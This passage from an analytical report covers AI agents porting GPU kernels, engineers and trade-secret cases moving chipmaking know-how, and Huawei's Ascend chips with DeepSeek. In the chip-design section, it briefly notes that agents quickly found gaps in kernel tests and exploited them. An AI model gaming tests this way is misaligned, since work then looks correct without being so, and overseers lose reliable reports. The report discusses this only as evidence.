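where K is its running time, B is the time of Huawei's existing kernel and L is the shortest time that the chip's published limits allow. If B is 10 milliseconds and L is 4, a kernel that takes 7 milliseconds scores 0.67. One that only matches the existing kernel scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. Anything above 1 goes to a person for review, since the measurement or the limit must be wrong.

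CANN Bench's public leaderboard is still in preparation, so the benchmark has not yet shown how well any model writes Ascend kernels. Gao and colleagues cite an encouraging result from other researchers, whose agent kept a memory of its earlier attempts and raised the share of correct Ascend kernels from 11 to 83 per cent. Huawei also designed the benchmark's score to be used in training future agents. Models have seen fewer examples of Ascend kernels than of CUDA ones because far fewer people have written them, but an agent with a good automatic test can produce its own examples.

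### Two ports to AMD hardware

In January 2026, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had ported an entire CUDA backend to AMD's ROCm in 30 minutes. The user said the only real difficulty was that the two platforms arrange data differently. The user did not describe the program, and AMD designed much of ROCm to resemble CUDA, so a simple program might need little more than translation. The post shows that porting can be quick, but it is weak evidence about porting kernels whose speed matters.

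Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, described a larger case at an AMD event in July 2026. To try out AMD's chips, a single engineer connected a rack of MI355X accelerators to Claude and told it to get the machine working, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. 李's Chinese-language report, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, adds that the company had expected a big project. The engineer left Claude running over the weekend and on Monday had a chart showing that the performance of a leading Anthropic model had kept climbing.

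*Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports figures that Anthropic gave in November. Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing running for one model, a job that Anthropic thinks could otherwise have taken up to 12 months. Claude wrote almost all of the kernels without help. Only the three-day figure is a measurement, and it does not cover generating the answer, the other half of inference.

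Anthropic started from a strong position. Claude could check its work against the output of a working inference program, and Anthropic already used Google's chips, so its engineers had probably separated much of their software from CUDA. Both companies also benefit from this account. Anthropic sells Claude, and AMD announced in July that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next accelerators, starting in the first half of 2027. AMD may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic under the deal. The commitment is some evidence that the port worked, since Anthropic would otherwise be left with many slow chips.

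The contribution of AMD's documentation is harder to establish. SemiAnalysis thinks AMD is well placed for work by agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent can read them. AMD has also begun to package its engineers' advice for coding agents, including Claude, under the name AMD Skills, but it released this in August, after the weekend that Brown described. Nobody has published a comparison of the same port with and without AMD's documents. The closest evidence comes from D2K-Bench, where an expert's notes raised the average speed of five models by about a third, though on Nvidia's hardware.

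The benchmarks also provide little evidence about whether agents can make many techniques work together across many servers, the problem that troubled AMD longest. Most of the tasks involve one kernel at a time, which an agent can test on a single chip, but a fault that appears only when hundreds of chips exchange data takes hundreds of chips to reproduce. A company with few accelerators to spare could repeat Anthropic's weekend effort with one rack, but it would find the work across many servers much harder.

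### Invention, chip design and the factory

An agent porting software has a working original, an exact test of correctness and a running time to improve on. A researcher looking for a new way to train AI models has none of these. The experiments are also slower, random variation can hide a small gain, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Agents are therefore likely to replace expertise in porting some time before they replace expertise in inventing new training methods.

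D2K-Bench offers some evidence for this order, though only for kernels. Li and colleagues also had the models write their own designs without the notes. An AI judge scored these against the experts' design choices, and the models' averages ranged from 59 to 73 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra got most of its gain from the notes on the algorithm alone, so even the strongest model had missed some of the experts' ideas.

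The boundary between the two is not sharp, however. GPT-6 Astra beat expert kernels without seeing the experts' designs, so some of its own designs must have been good. It could test each design in seconds, which suggests that the speed and reliability of the test matter at least as much as whether a task counts as invention.

Chip design lies somewhere between kernels and training research. Simulators give designers fairly quick answers, and a 15-person team at Anthropic is using Claude to design the company's own chip. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* reports that the engineers expect Claude to help them finish in less time than Nvidia and AMD take, though this is a forecast from the company that sells Claude. A simulator also only approximates a chip that does not exist yet. Agents quickly found the gaps in kernel tests, and a design tuned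 to a simulator's flaws would look excellent until the chip was made. Somebody still has to know which of the simulator's figures to believe, as the weapons designers did with their computer models.

Feedback is slowest in chip factories. An agent that tried a new kernel every ten minutes would get through 432 versions in three days, while a chip engineer who has to wait three months for the final electrical tests can complete about four rounds a year. Partial test runs and parallel trials narrow the difference, but each trial takes wafers and machine time that the factory could have used to make chips for sale.

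Agents in a factory would also need its records of past faults, which companies do not publish the way programmers publish kernels. TSMC has more of these records than SMIC and processes more wafers, so AI tools for improving yield could help TSMC at least as much as the companies behind it.

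## How expertise moves with engineers, licences and design contracts

A company that lacks a leading firm's records and experience can try to hire the people who have them. If people carry tacit knowledge with them, their new employer should be able to do noticeably more soon after they arrive. Chipmakers have poached from one another for decades, so some companies' abilities can be compared before and after the hires.

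### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and helped develop its FinFET process, according to AppleInsider. FinFETs are transistors with an upright fin, and they leak less current than flat transistors. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for promotion, taught in South Korea and joined Samsung in July 2011. Early in 2015 Samsung began mass-producing 14-nanometre FinFET chips, a few months ahead of TSMC's comparable process, and won part of Apple's order for that year's iPhone processor.

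TSMC sued Liang. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year, relying on outside experts' comparison of the two companies' processes, according to 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business*. Seven key process areas were nearly identical. In one type of transistor, Samsung's silicon-germanium had the same diamond shape as TSMC's, while IBM, Samsung's former technology partner, used a U shape.

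Business Next, a Taiwanese magazine, credits Liang with pushing Samsung past TSMC almost single-handedly, but the dates suggest he played a smaller role. Samsung's chips began to resemble TSMC's with its 45-nanometre generation, which was on sale by 2010, before Liang officially joined. Samsung also had plenty of money and years of its own FinFET research. The lead didn't last, since Apple gave TSMC the whole order for its 2016 processor while Liang was still at Samsung.

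Liang moved to SMIC as joint chief executive in October 2017, when the company was making 28-nanometre chips. In December 2020 he wrote a resignation letter, though he did not go through with resigning. He wrote in it that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology in three years, and that this takes most companies ten.

| Process | TSMC, volume production | SMIC, volume production | Lag |
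|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |

The last row of the table comes from Grunewald and Phenicie. The table shows that SMIC was no closer to TSMC after Liang arrived than before. Keeping pace was still an achievement, because Taiwan's UMC and GlobalFoundries both gave up on smaller nodes in 2018, though for commercial reasons. SMIC also had other help. It had been working on 14 nanometres with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec since 2015, it had state money, and it could still buy most of the machines it wanted. Liang probably helped SMIC avoid some mistakes, but nobody can say how many years that saved.

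### Founders from Nvidia and AMD

Chip design should spread more easily than manufacturing, since a design team needs computers, software and a manufacturer willing to take its orders. Three Chinese start-ups recruited heavily from American GPU companies.

| Company | Founded | Where its leaders came from | First large GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | 2019 | Executives and architects from AMD, Nvidia and Huawei, under a founder from outside the chip industry | BR100, August 2022 |
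| MetaX | 2020 | AMD's GPU design teams | C500, 2023 |
| Moore Threads | 2020 | Nvidia's head of business in China, with Nvidia engineers | S60 graphics card, March 2022 |

Each of these companies released its first product 18 months to three years after it was founded. Biren's chip also performed well on an industry benchmark. Grunewald and Phenicie report that a Biren server answered 14,000 language-model queries a second, compared with 12,000 to 19,000 for servers with the A100, then Nvidia's leading accelerator. The benchmark used a model a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, so it gives little idea of how the chip would have handled a large one.

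Biren depended on TSMC to make the chip, and lost access to the foundry after the American rules of October 2022. Its engineers kept their skills but had to design for whatever process they could get.

Moore Threads had trouble with software. Its S80 card of late 2022 had a higher theoretical speed than Nvidia's mid-range RTX 3060, but in early tests it ran many games more slowly than budget Nvidia cards with a fraction of its theoretical speed. The company had hired people who knew how a good driver works, but it still had to write one and tune it for thousands of games. It also reportedly licensed graphics technology from the British firm Imagination, so even the hardware did not come entirely from what its engineers had learned at Nvidia.

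### One expert or a whole team

Boris Groysberg, a management scholar, and two colleagues found in 2008 that when star analysts at Wall Street banks changed employers, their performance fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years. It fell most for those who moved alone or joined a weaker firm. Chip engineers probably lose more when they move, because they depend on machines and hundreds of colleagues, while analysts can take their spreadsheets and contacts with them.

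Each engineer working on a chip process knows only a small part of it. One may know how a particular etching machine drifts, and another which electrical fault that drift causes three steps later. Either can explain his own part to a new employer, but the habit of ringing each other when a wafer looks odd, and the knowledge of whom to ring, stay behind. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) reports that the court in Liang's case also forbade him to reveal information about TSMC's research staff, to stop Samsung from recruiting them.

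A single expert can still be very valuable to a company that already has the documents. The memory maker CXMT says it obtained 2.8 terabytes of technical files from Qimonda, a German memory company that went bankrupt in 2009. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a former vice-president of technology at Qimonda. According to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Kuesters could tell CXMT which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to move a memory cell from the laboratory into volume production. An expert can quickly pass on this kind of judgement, even though it takes decades to acquire. However, the analysts infer his contribution from his career, and CXMT was also hiring from Micron, Samsung and Taiwan.

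Companies seeking expertise can hire an individual, or license a technology and hire the team behind it, and 2025 provided an example of each. Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice-president who had spent two decades at TSMC, retired in July and joined Intel that autumn. TSMC sued him in November. Intel had already developed its newest process, 18A, before he arrived, so his expertise is only one possible cause of any improvement in its yields since then. In December Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running trained AI models, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and hired its founder and much of its team. Nvidia announced a Groq chip as part of its Rubin generation just three months later, but the design was already well advanced when the engineers joined.

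### The TSMC and Samsung cases

Courts in Taiwan and South Korea have recently examined what departing engineers take with them. Chen Li-ming had worked on yield at TSMC before joining the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies equipment to TSMC. From 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential information, and they photographed etching data for the 2-nanometre process. According to prosecutors cited by the Taipei Times (2026), Tokyo Electron could use the data to evaluate and improve its machines and win more places on TSMC's production lines.

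The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison in April 2026 and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that the Supreme Court dismissed the last TSMC engineers' appeals in July. Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese arm has to pay NT$150 million, about $4.6 million, most of it to TSMC. The parent company said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology reached anyone else. On 27 March 2026, judges extended the detention of two defendants, citing chat messages and logs from TSMC's monitoring system. One of the two admitted copying secrets and sending them to Chen but denied breaking the National Security Act.

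The Samsung case concerns a whole manufacturing process, which cost the company 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion). The 18-nanometre process makes DRAM, the ordinary memory chips that also go into HBM stacks. 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, recounts the testimony of a former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, who had worked there for 28 years. He told the appeal court in September that CXMT's first recipe for such a process was poor. A Samsung process engineer surnamed Park then arrived with 12 handwritten pages, and CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe, whose order hardly changed afterwards.

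Jeon was sure that the recipe was Samsung's because CXMT ordered a full set of equipment for its production line at once in 2018, for about 1.5 trillion won, which he thought nobody would do without a recipe they knew would work. This is an inference, and Jeon had denied everything at his first trial. He was sentenced to seven years and began to confess on appeal, where an admission might shorten his sentence. In earlier testimony, reported in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*, he said that CXMT had no research facilities when it started and never meant to develop the process itself.

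Most of the other defendants say they did not know of any stolen recipe, and that former Samsung engineers worked out the process by pooling their experience and memories. Park could settle the matter, but he is a fugitive in China. Either way, CXMT needed more than one person. It had hired an investment planner, a head of development and a process engineer from Samsung, and later a second development team, whose members prosecutors say earned three to five times their Samsung salaries.

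The head of development, surnamed Kim, received six years on appeal. South Korea's Supreme Court sent his case back early in 2026 because the lower courts had treated the exchange of secrets among accomplices as internal sharing. According to LexBlog, acquiring, using and disclosing a secret are now separate offences, so a team that carries pieces of a process abroad and combines them there risks more charges. Asia Business Daily reports that Kim's new sentence was harsher.

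### Why the accused wanted documents

The engineers took papers to their new jobs as well as their experience, partly because much of the knowledge behind a process is not tacit. Nobody remembers the temperature, gas flow and duration of 615 steps. In another case, TSMC asked a court to protect files that recorded layer thicknesses, cleaning solutions and quality indicators for its plants. An experienced engineer knows how to use such details but cannot reproduce them from memory.

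In a case about a much older 0.13-micrometre process, TSMC's lawyers told the court that a competitor with such files could copy TSMC's successful experience and greatly shorten its own learning curve. A company seeking secrecy has reason to say this, but the argument would make little sense if the files were useless without the engineers.

Park's notes suggest how the two fit together. Twelve pages for 615 steps is about 50 a page, or roughly one line each. Prosecutors say he recorded equipment specifications, the sequence and how to optimise yield, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. A stranger could hardly have built a production line from notes that short, but one line per step may have been enough for former Samsung engineers, who already knew what most of the steps were for.

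Documents can also make up for missing colleagues. Bizhankook, a South Korean outlet, describes engineers who collected design data for a Chinese equipment project from the several companies where they worked. Each had only fragments, but together these formed the design of one complete machine. From September 2022 the group kept its files on a shared server in one member's home, in a folder called "Korean Data Archive".

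Some engineers want company documents mainly to impress a prospective employer. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK hynix employee who leaked image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies while looking for work, including at Huawei's chip arm.

Court records overrepresent explicit knowledge, though, because prosecutors can prove that somebody photographed a file but can seldom prove that he taught a colleague to recognise a bad wafer, which is often legal anyway. The cases are therefore good evidence that explicit knowledge is valuable, but not of how much tacit knowledge moved with it.

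### Buying know-how lawfully

Cloud companies that want their own accelerators usually hire a design-services company such as Broadcom, Marvell or Alchip. The customer decides what the chip should compute, how much memory it needs and how its processor blocks work together, and its engineers describe this logic in code. The design-services company turns the code into a physical layout, adds its own circuits for moving data on and off the chip, arranges packaging and testing, and often orders the wafers from TSMC.

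Design contracts let a small team develop its own chip. OpenAI had about 40 people working on its first chip early in 2025, led by a former Google TPU engineer, and in October it announced a plan with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators. The customer learns which of its architectural choices worked by running its own models on the finished chip and measuring the results. It learns much less about the circuits it bought. The seller typically delivers them as finished blocks, with a data sheet and a simulation model, and keeps the test results from earlier chips that explain why each block was designed as it was.

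Google still buys such services after more than a decade of making TPUs. Amazon bought a design company, Annapurna Labs, in 2015, and still uses outside firms for parts of its Trainium chips. Both companies may do this as much to save money as because they lack the expertise. Broadcom can sell the same circuit to several customers, so each pays less than it would to develop the circuit alone and may have little reason to learn how to make it.

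AMD's venture with Hygon went further, because it transferred a design. In 2016 AMD, which had lost $660 million the year before, agreed to license its new Zen processor core to a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties. They set up two companies. AMD held 51 per cent of the first, which owned the licensed technology, and 30 per cent of the second, Hygon, which designed and sold the chips. Hygon had no earlier products, but in 2018 it was selling a server processor nearly identical to AMD's own, with Chinese encryption added.

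In June 2019 the US government put both companies on its trade blacklist, which ended AMD's help. AMD had licensed only one generation, so Hygon received neither the later Zen designs nor the reasons for the changes in them. Hygon still released further generations of processors, which it describes as its own work, and a line of AI accelerators whose software resembles AMD's ROCm. Its engineers had evidently learned enough to modify and extend a working design. They also had several years of practice, paying customers and state backing, so the licence explains less of their later progress than of their start.

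### How quickly each kind arrives

| Expertise | How it arrived | Time before it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Order and settings of process steps | Notes or memories, read by people from the same company | Months |
| Which design choices to keep or drop | One senior expert with the documents at hand | Probably months |
| Architecture of an accelerator | A group of experienced designers | 18 months to 3 years, to a first chip |
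| A complete processor design | A licence with the seller's help | About 2 years, to a product on sale |
| High yield at low cost | Practice in the company's own factory | Several years |
| A mature software stack | Practice with the company's own chips and customers | Several years |

The expertise in the last two rows depends on a particular factory, or on a particular chip and its customers, so recruits can't bring it with them. The faults are new, but experienced people shorten the work because they know where to look.

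CXMT had nearly everything a hired team can provide, as well as a city government that paid for most of its first phase and put up with almost a decade of losses totalling 36.65 billion yuan. It still took seven years to get from Park's notes to mass production at 18 nanometres in 2023, though it had begun making a slightly older generation in 2019. Wang, Xie and Patel estimate that its newer DDR5 memory costs over 30 per cent more per bit than its rivals'. They expect it to have about 17 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity in 2027 but to ship only 12 per cent of the bits, so each wafer would yield about 30 per cent less memory than the average. Export controls on equipment account for part of that shortfall, so at most the rest reflects what CXMT's engineers have yet to learn.

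The expertise engineers bring with them also starts to go out of date when they leave. Chen Li-ming knew TSMC's factories from working there, but he had to keep asking former colleagues for the 2-nanometre data because the process had advanced since he left.

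## A rival's attempt: Huawei's Ascend chips and DeepSeek

Huawei can hire experienced chip engineers, but until recently nobody had much experience training leading AI models on Huawei's chips. Huawei and its customers had to build up that experience themselves. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, whose first reported attempt failed.

### From the first Ascend to the failed run of 2025

Huawei announced the Ascend 910 in October 2018, together with CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, and began selling the chip the following August. TSMC made it until American rules cut Huawei off in 2020, and SMIC took over with the 910B.

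CANN arrived eleven years after CUDA. According to Huxiu, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, told reporters that the first obstacle Ascend met was software, not hardware. He said it was still huge two years earlier, because researchers had grown up with CUDA and were used to running PyTorch on it, but that the problem was now disappearing.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad, and Chinese officials then encouraged it to replace Nvidia's chips with Ascends. The Financial Times reported that August that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the team could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, kept the Ascends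 for inference and missed R2's planned May launch.

The Financial Times relied on three unnamed sources, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). SemiAnalysis also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the model, perhaps relying on the same people. The failure is therefore fairly credible, but its cause is less certain. Industry sources told the newspaper that Chinese chips in general lagged behind Nvidia's in stability, chip-to-chip connections and software.

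DeepSeek had Huawei's engineers working alongside it, and presumably Huawei's documents too, but these did not close the gap. DeepSeek closed it with Nvidia's machines. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation. The outcome seems to put the blame on Huawei's hardware and software, although Huawei was training large models on Ascend chips at about the same time.

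### Huawei's own models

*Pangu Ultra* (April 2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes the first of these. The team used 8,192 Ascend chips to train a model with 135 billion parameters, all active for every token, on 13.2 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 and about 30 per cent as many as Llama 3.1. Ascend chips could therefore complete a larger training run than those DeepSeek was known for.

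A month later Huawei reported training a mixture-of-experts model, the kind DeepSeek builds, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The training run reached 30 per cent utilisation, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), compared with 44 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips. If both figures are accurate and comparable, a developer using Ascends would need nearly one and a half times the peak computing speed to do the same work.

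Huawei had fitted the model to its chips. Its engineers used simulations to choose the model's dimensions, so they needed fewer costly experiments on real hardware, and they reworked how the chips exchanged data and used memory. DeepSeek, by contrast, had spent years fitting its designs to Nvidia's GPUs, and had trained V3 in an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 910C does not support natively. Huawei's engineers may have known how to train a model on Ascend without knowing how to train DeepSeek's. If so, neither company had the expertise to do that in 2025, and they had to develop it together.

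Huawei's results are self-reported, and the company had a strong incentive to show its chips at their best. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the hardware alone stopped DeepSeek.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Developers use accelerators for three kinds of work, and a chip that does one well may do another badly.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The chips combine their corrections to the model's parameters after each batch of text, so one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. For Llama 3.1, Meta reported a rate close to one interruption per chip every five years.

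| Chips working together | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 8 | 228 days |
| 1,000 | 44 hours |
| 8,192 | 5 hours |
| 50,000 | 53 minutes |

Engineers have to find each fault and restart the run from the last saved copy. Stability matters so much because a software flaw that nobody notices on eight chips can make a run on 50,000 unworkable.

Inference is less demanding than training in some ways. Each request needs only a small group of chips, and if one fails, another group can repeat the request. The chips also only run the model forward, whereas in training they must also work backward through it to calculate how to adjust it. But users notice delays of a fraction of a second, and generating an answer depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. A cluster that pre-trains models well can therefore still be slow or expensive for inference.

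Post-training adapts a pre-trained model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Some of it resembles pre-training with less data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the chips adjust the model towards the better ones. The chips alternate between inference and training, so the engineers need software that handles both. Post-training usually takes much less computing than pre-training, though, so a failed run wastes less computing.

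DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, so the 2025 report of a failed "training" run for R2 could refer to either pretraining or post-training.

### The 1.6-trillion-parameter test

On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that Huawei and three local research institutes had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the team adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, which is harder than the common shortcut of adding a small set of new parameters and training only those.

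A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the parameter itself, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. For this model that comes to 26 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 200 Ascend 910Cs. A thousand chips would leave ample room for intermediate results.

A thousand 910Cs would be far too few to pre-train a model the size of V4-Pro. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or about 57 days on its 2,048 H800s. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Huawei reported for Pangu, a thousand 910Cs would need about seven months to train V3, which has less than half as many parameters as V4-Pro.

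The organisations named in the announcement did not include DeepSeek, which publishes its models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can post-train them. James (2026) points out in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the team gave no benchmark results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved. The announcement is decent evidence that Ascend software can run every step of training on a model this large, but not that it can do so quickly or for long.

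Other companies have pre-trained models on Chinese chips. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing AI company also known as Z.ai, announced an image generator that it had trained entirely on Ascend chips, according to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). Zhipu used MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model* notes. A larger case came in June, when the food-delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on roughly 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China. The strongest models of 2024 needed clusters of about that size. If another supplier made Meituan's chips, the case is evidence for Chinese accelerators in general more than for Huawei's.

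### What Huawei and DeepSeek learned from each other

DeepSeek began adapting its models to Chinese chips soon after the failure. In August 2025 it released V3.1 and said the model's number format suited the next generation of domestic chips, according to Fortune (2025). The format, called UE8M0, restricts the scale factors for 8-bit numbers to powers of two, which simplifies the circuits that apply them. Huawei added 8-bit floating-point units in the Ascend 950, the generation after the 910C. DeepSeek's engineers had evidently planned for hardware they could not yet buy, so they must have known something of the chipmakers' plans.

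DeepSeek let Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, test V4 before its release. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* calls this a departure from normal practice. Early access gives a chipmaker time to write and tune kernels before customers start using the model. Nvidia has usually had this advantage, which AMD has often lacked.

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek, working with Huawei, released Ascend versions of its main programming tools, built on CANN, according to *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026). They included DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices; FlashMLA, which runs DeepSeek's compressed attention; and DeepEP, which exchanges data between chips holding different experts. DeepSeek had published all three for Nvidia's GPUs 19 months earlier, in February 2025. The release also added Ascend support to TileLang,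 a tile-based kernel language similar to Triton.

Shan and Patel explain the partnership as a trade. Huawei has chips and the basic software for them, but apart from the team behind its own Pangu models, it has no leading laboratory to prove that they work. DeepSeek has leading models and excellent kernel programmers but cannot buy all the computing power it needs. Huawei gets demanding programs to test its chips with, and DeepSeek gets a supplier that American rules cannot cut off in the same way. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, perhaps by 2027.

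DeepSeek's programming skill came partly from outside AI. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, has roots in high-frequency trading, where firms compete to save billionths of a second. CSIS thinks this background helps to explain DeepSeek's success. Huawei could not easily have hired such a team, because some of the team's knowledge was about how DeepSeek's own models behaved.

This kind of exchange has mostly taken place between Nvidia and the developers who use CUDA, but Huawei and DeepSeek now have a smaller one of their own. It produces kernels, which are explicit knowledge that any Ascend customer can download. The reasons for the engineers' choices, and the designs they tried and dropped, mostly stay within the two companies.

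Liao thinks this kind of work is also eroding CUDA's advantage. Over the past 18 months, he said, leading models have become so intricate that PyTorch alone can no longer run them efficiently, so researchers have to write large kernels in new languages. When every laboratory has to write new kernels, CUDA's large stock of existing ones matters less. But many more people still write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia supports the new languages too.

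### What the 950PR measurements show

SemiAnalysis's engineers have also tested the Ascend 950PR. Their chip had 28 "cube" cores, which multiply matrices, and 56 "vector" cores, which do most other arithmetic. Shan and Patel made the vector cores follow chains of addresses through memory. Each read gives the location of the next, so the chip cannot fetch data in advance, and the time per read is the true memory delay.

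The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of the program running, and 182 with 56. Starting 64 copies instead of 56 more than doubled the delay, to 391 nanoseconds, apparently because the last eight had to wait for a free core.

They also worked out the chip's layout. They timed reads of the same addresses from every core and found two groups of cores with different timing patterns, which matched the chip's two dies. Then they kept one core busy while timing another, to see which cores slowed each other down by sharing resources. The results suggested that the cores were further grouped in threes.

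Kernel writers need to know these things, and anyone with a chip can learn them from a few days of tests. Collins would call this knowledge relational, since somebody only has to write it down. But the tests measured delays and layout, so they don't show how much of the chip's peak speed a kernel can reach.

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for its customers on Ascend 950s. During a two-hour sample, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged 98,000 tokens. Processing a request of that length from scratch in 277 milliseconds would require a speed of about 350,000 tokens a second for a single user. DeepSeek avoided most of this work because it had already processed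 and stored most of the text, so the short wait reflects its storage system more than the chip's computing speed.

The 138 tokens a second is better evidence, since the chips have to generate every token anew. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that each accelerator generated 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour in revenue at off-peak prices. DeepSeek claims "first-tier global performance" on speed and cost. It chose the sample and the figures, and revenue depends on its prices as well as on the hardware. But DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell, so anyone with both kinds of chip can now compare them.

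In 2025, by contrast, SemiAnalysis found that Western hardware still served most of DeepSeek's tokens.

### Huawei's claim that supply is the limit

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved up its plans for the next generation of Ascend chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of the Ascend 960 will arrive three quarters early and that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips. In remarks Huxiu published in October, Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters that the deciding question was how much the company could supply, not how hard it pushed its products.

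Xu said the 950PR was on sale in modest numbers, mainly for inference. Systems built on the 950DT, the training version, were still in testing, and he expected volume shipments around the end of the year. He called the training results so far very good and expected many companies to train on the 950DT from 2027. He thought supply and demand for AI chips would balance worldwide around 2029, and perhaps later in China. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about the domestic supply of advanced chips.

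These claims come from Huawei, which benefits if customers believe that it sells every chip it makes. Xu's statement that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China rests on the sales Huawei could count, and he conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Strong demand for Ascend also does not show that Chinese buyers would prefer it in an open market, because Washington limits what Nvidia may sell them and Beijing has discouraged them from buying the rest. Xu himself said that Ascend still lagged behind its competitors.

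The shortage itself is easier to believe. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI reached a similar view by looking at production, and Epoch AI blames memory. Huawei's own figures also support this. Liao expects six or seven large training clusters of about 200,000 chips each. They would take 1.2 to 1.4 million of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, leaving only 100,000 to 300,000 for inference.

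The scarcity of Ascend chips could also hide a shortage of expertise. While chips are scarce, they are most likely to go to laboratories with the skill and backing to make them work. If laboratories could buy as many as they liked, some might discover, as DeepSeek did in 2025, that they could not use them well.

### LineShine

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, offers evidence about the parts of a Chinese system that Ascend's results leave unclear. It entered the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers in first place in June 2026, and TOP500 (2026) still ranked it first in November. In the main test, which solves a huge set of equations in 64-bit numbers, it reached 2.198 exaflops (billion billion operations a second). That was about 80 per cent of its peak, compared with 66 per cent for El Capitan, the American machine it displaced.

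LineShine has no GPUs. According to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), each of the system's roughly 45,000 LX2 processors has 304 cores with built-in matrix units, plus 32 gigabytes of HBM that delivers about 4 terabytes a second. A Chinese network called LingQi connects the processors. Work on the hardware started in 2023, so the whole project took about three years.

LineShine's network and memory evidently work well together, because it also ranks first on HPCG, a test that depends much more on moving data than on arithmetic. A Chinese team can therefore build a fast machine out of tens of thousands of processors without Nvidia's network products, which supports Huawei's similar claims about its own systems.

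The evidence on memory is weaker. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, treats the HBM as Chinese-made and several generations behind the newest, and attributes the processor to Huawei. Dongarra describes the machine in more detail but does not identify who made the HBM, and he writes that the machine's makers have not said who manufactured the processor or on what process. Chinese companies had stockpiled foreign HBM before the United States restricted its export in December 2024, so the memory may be foreign.

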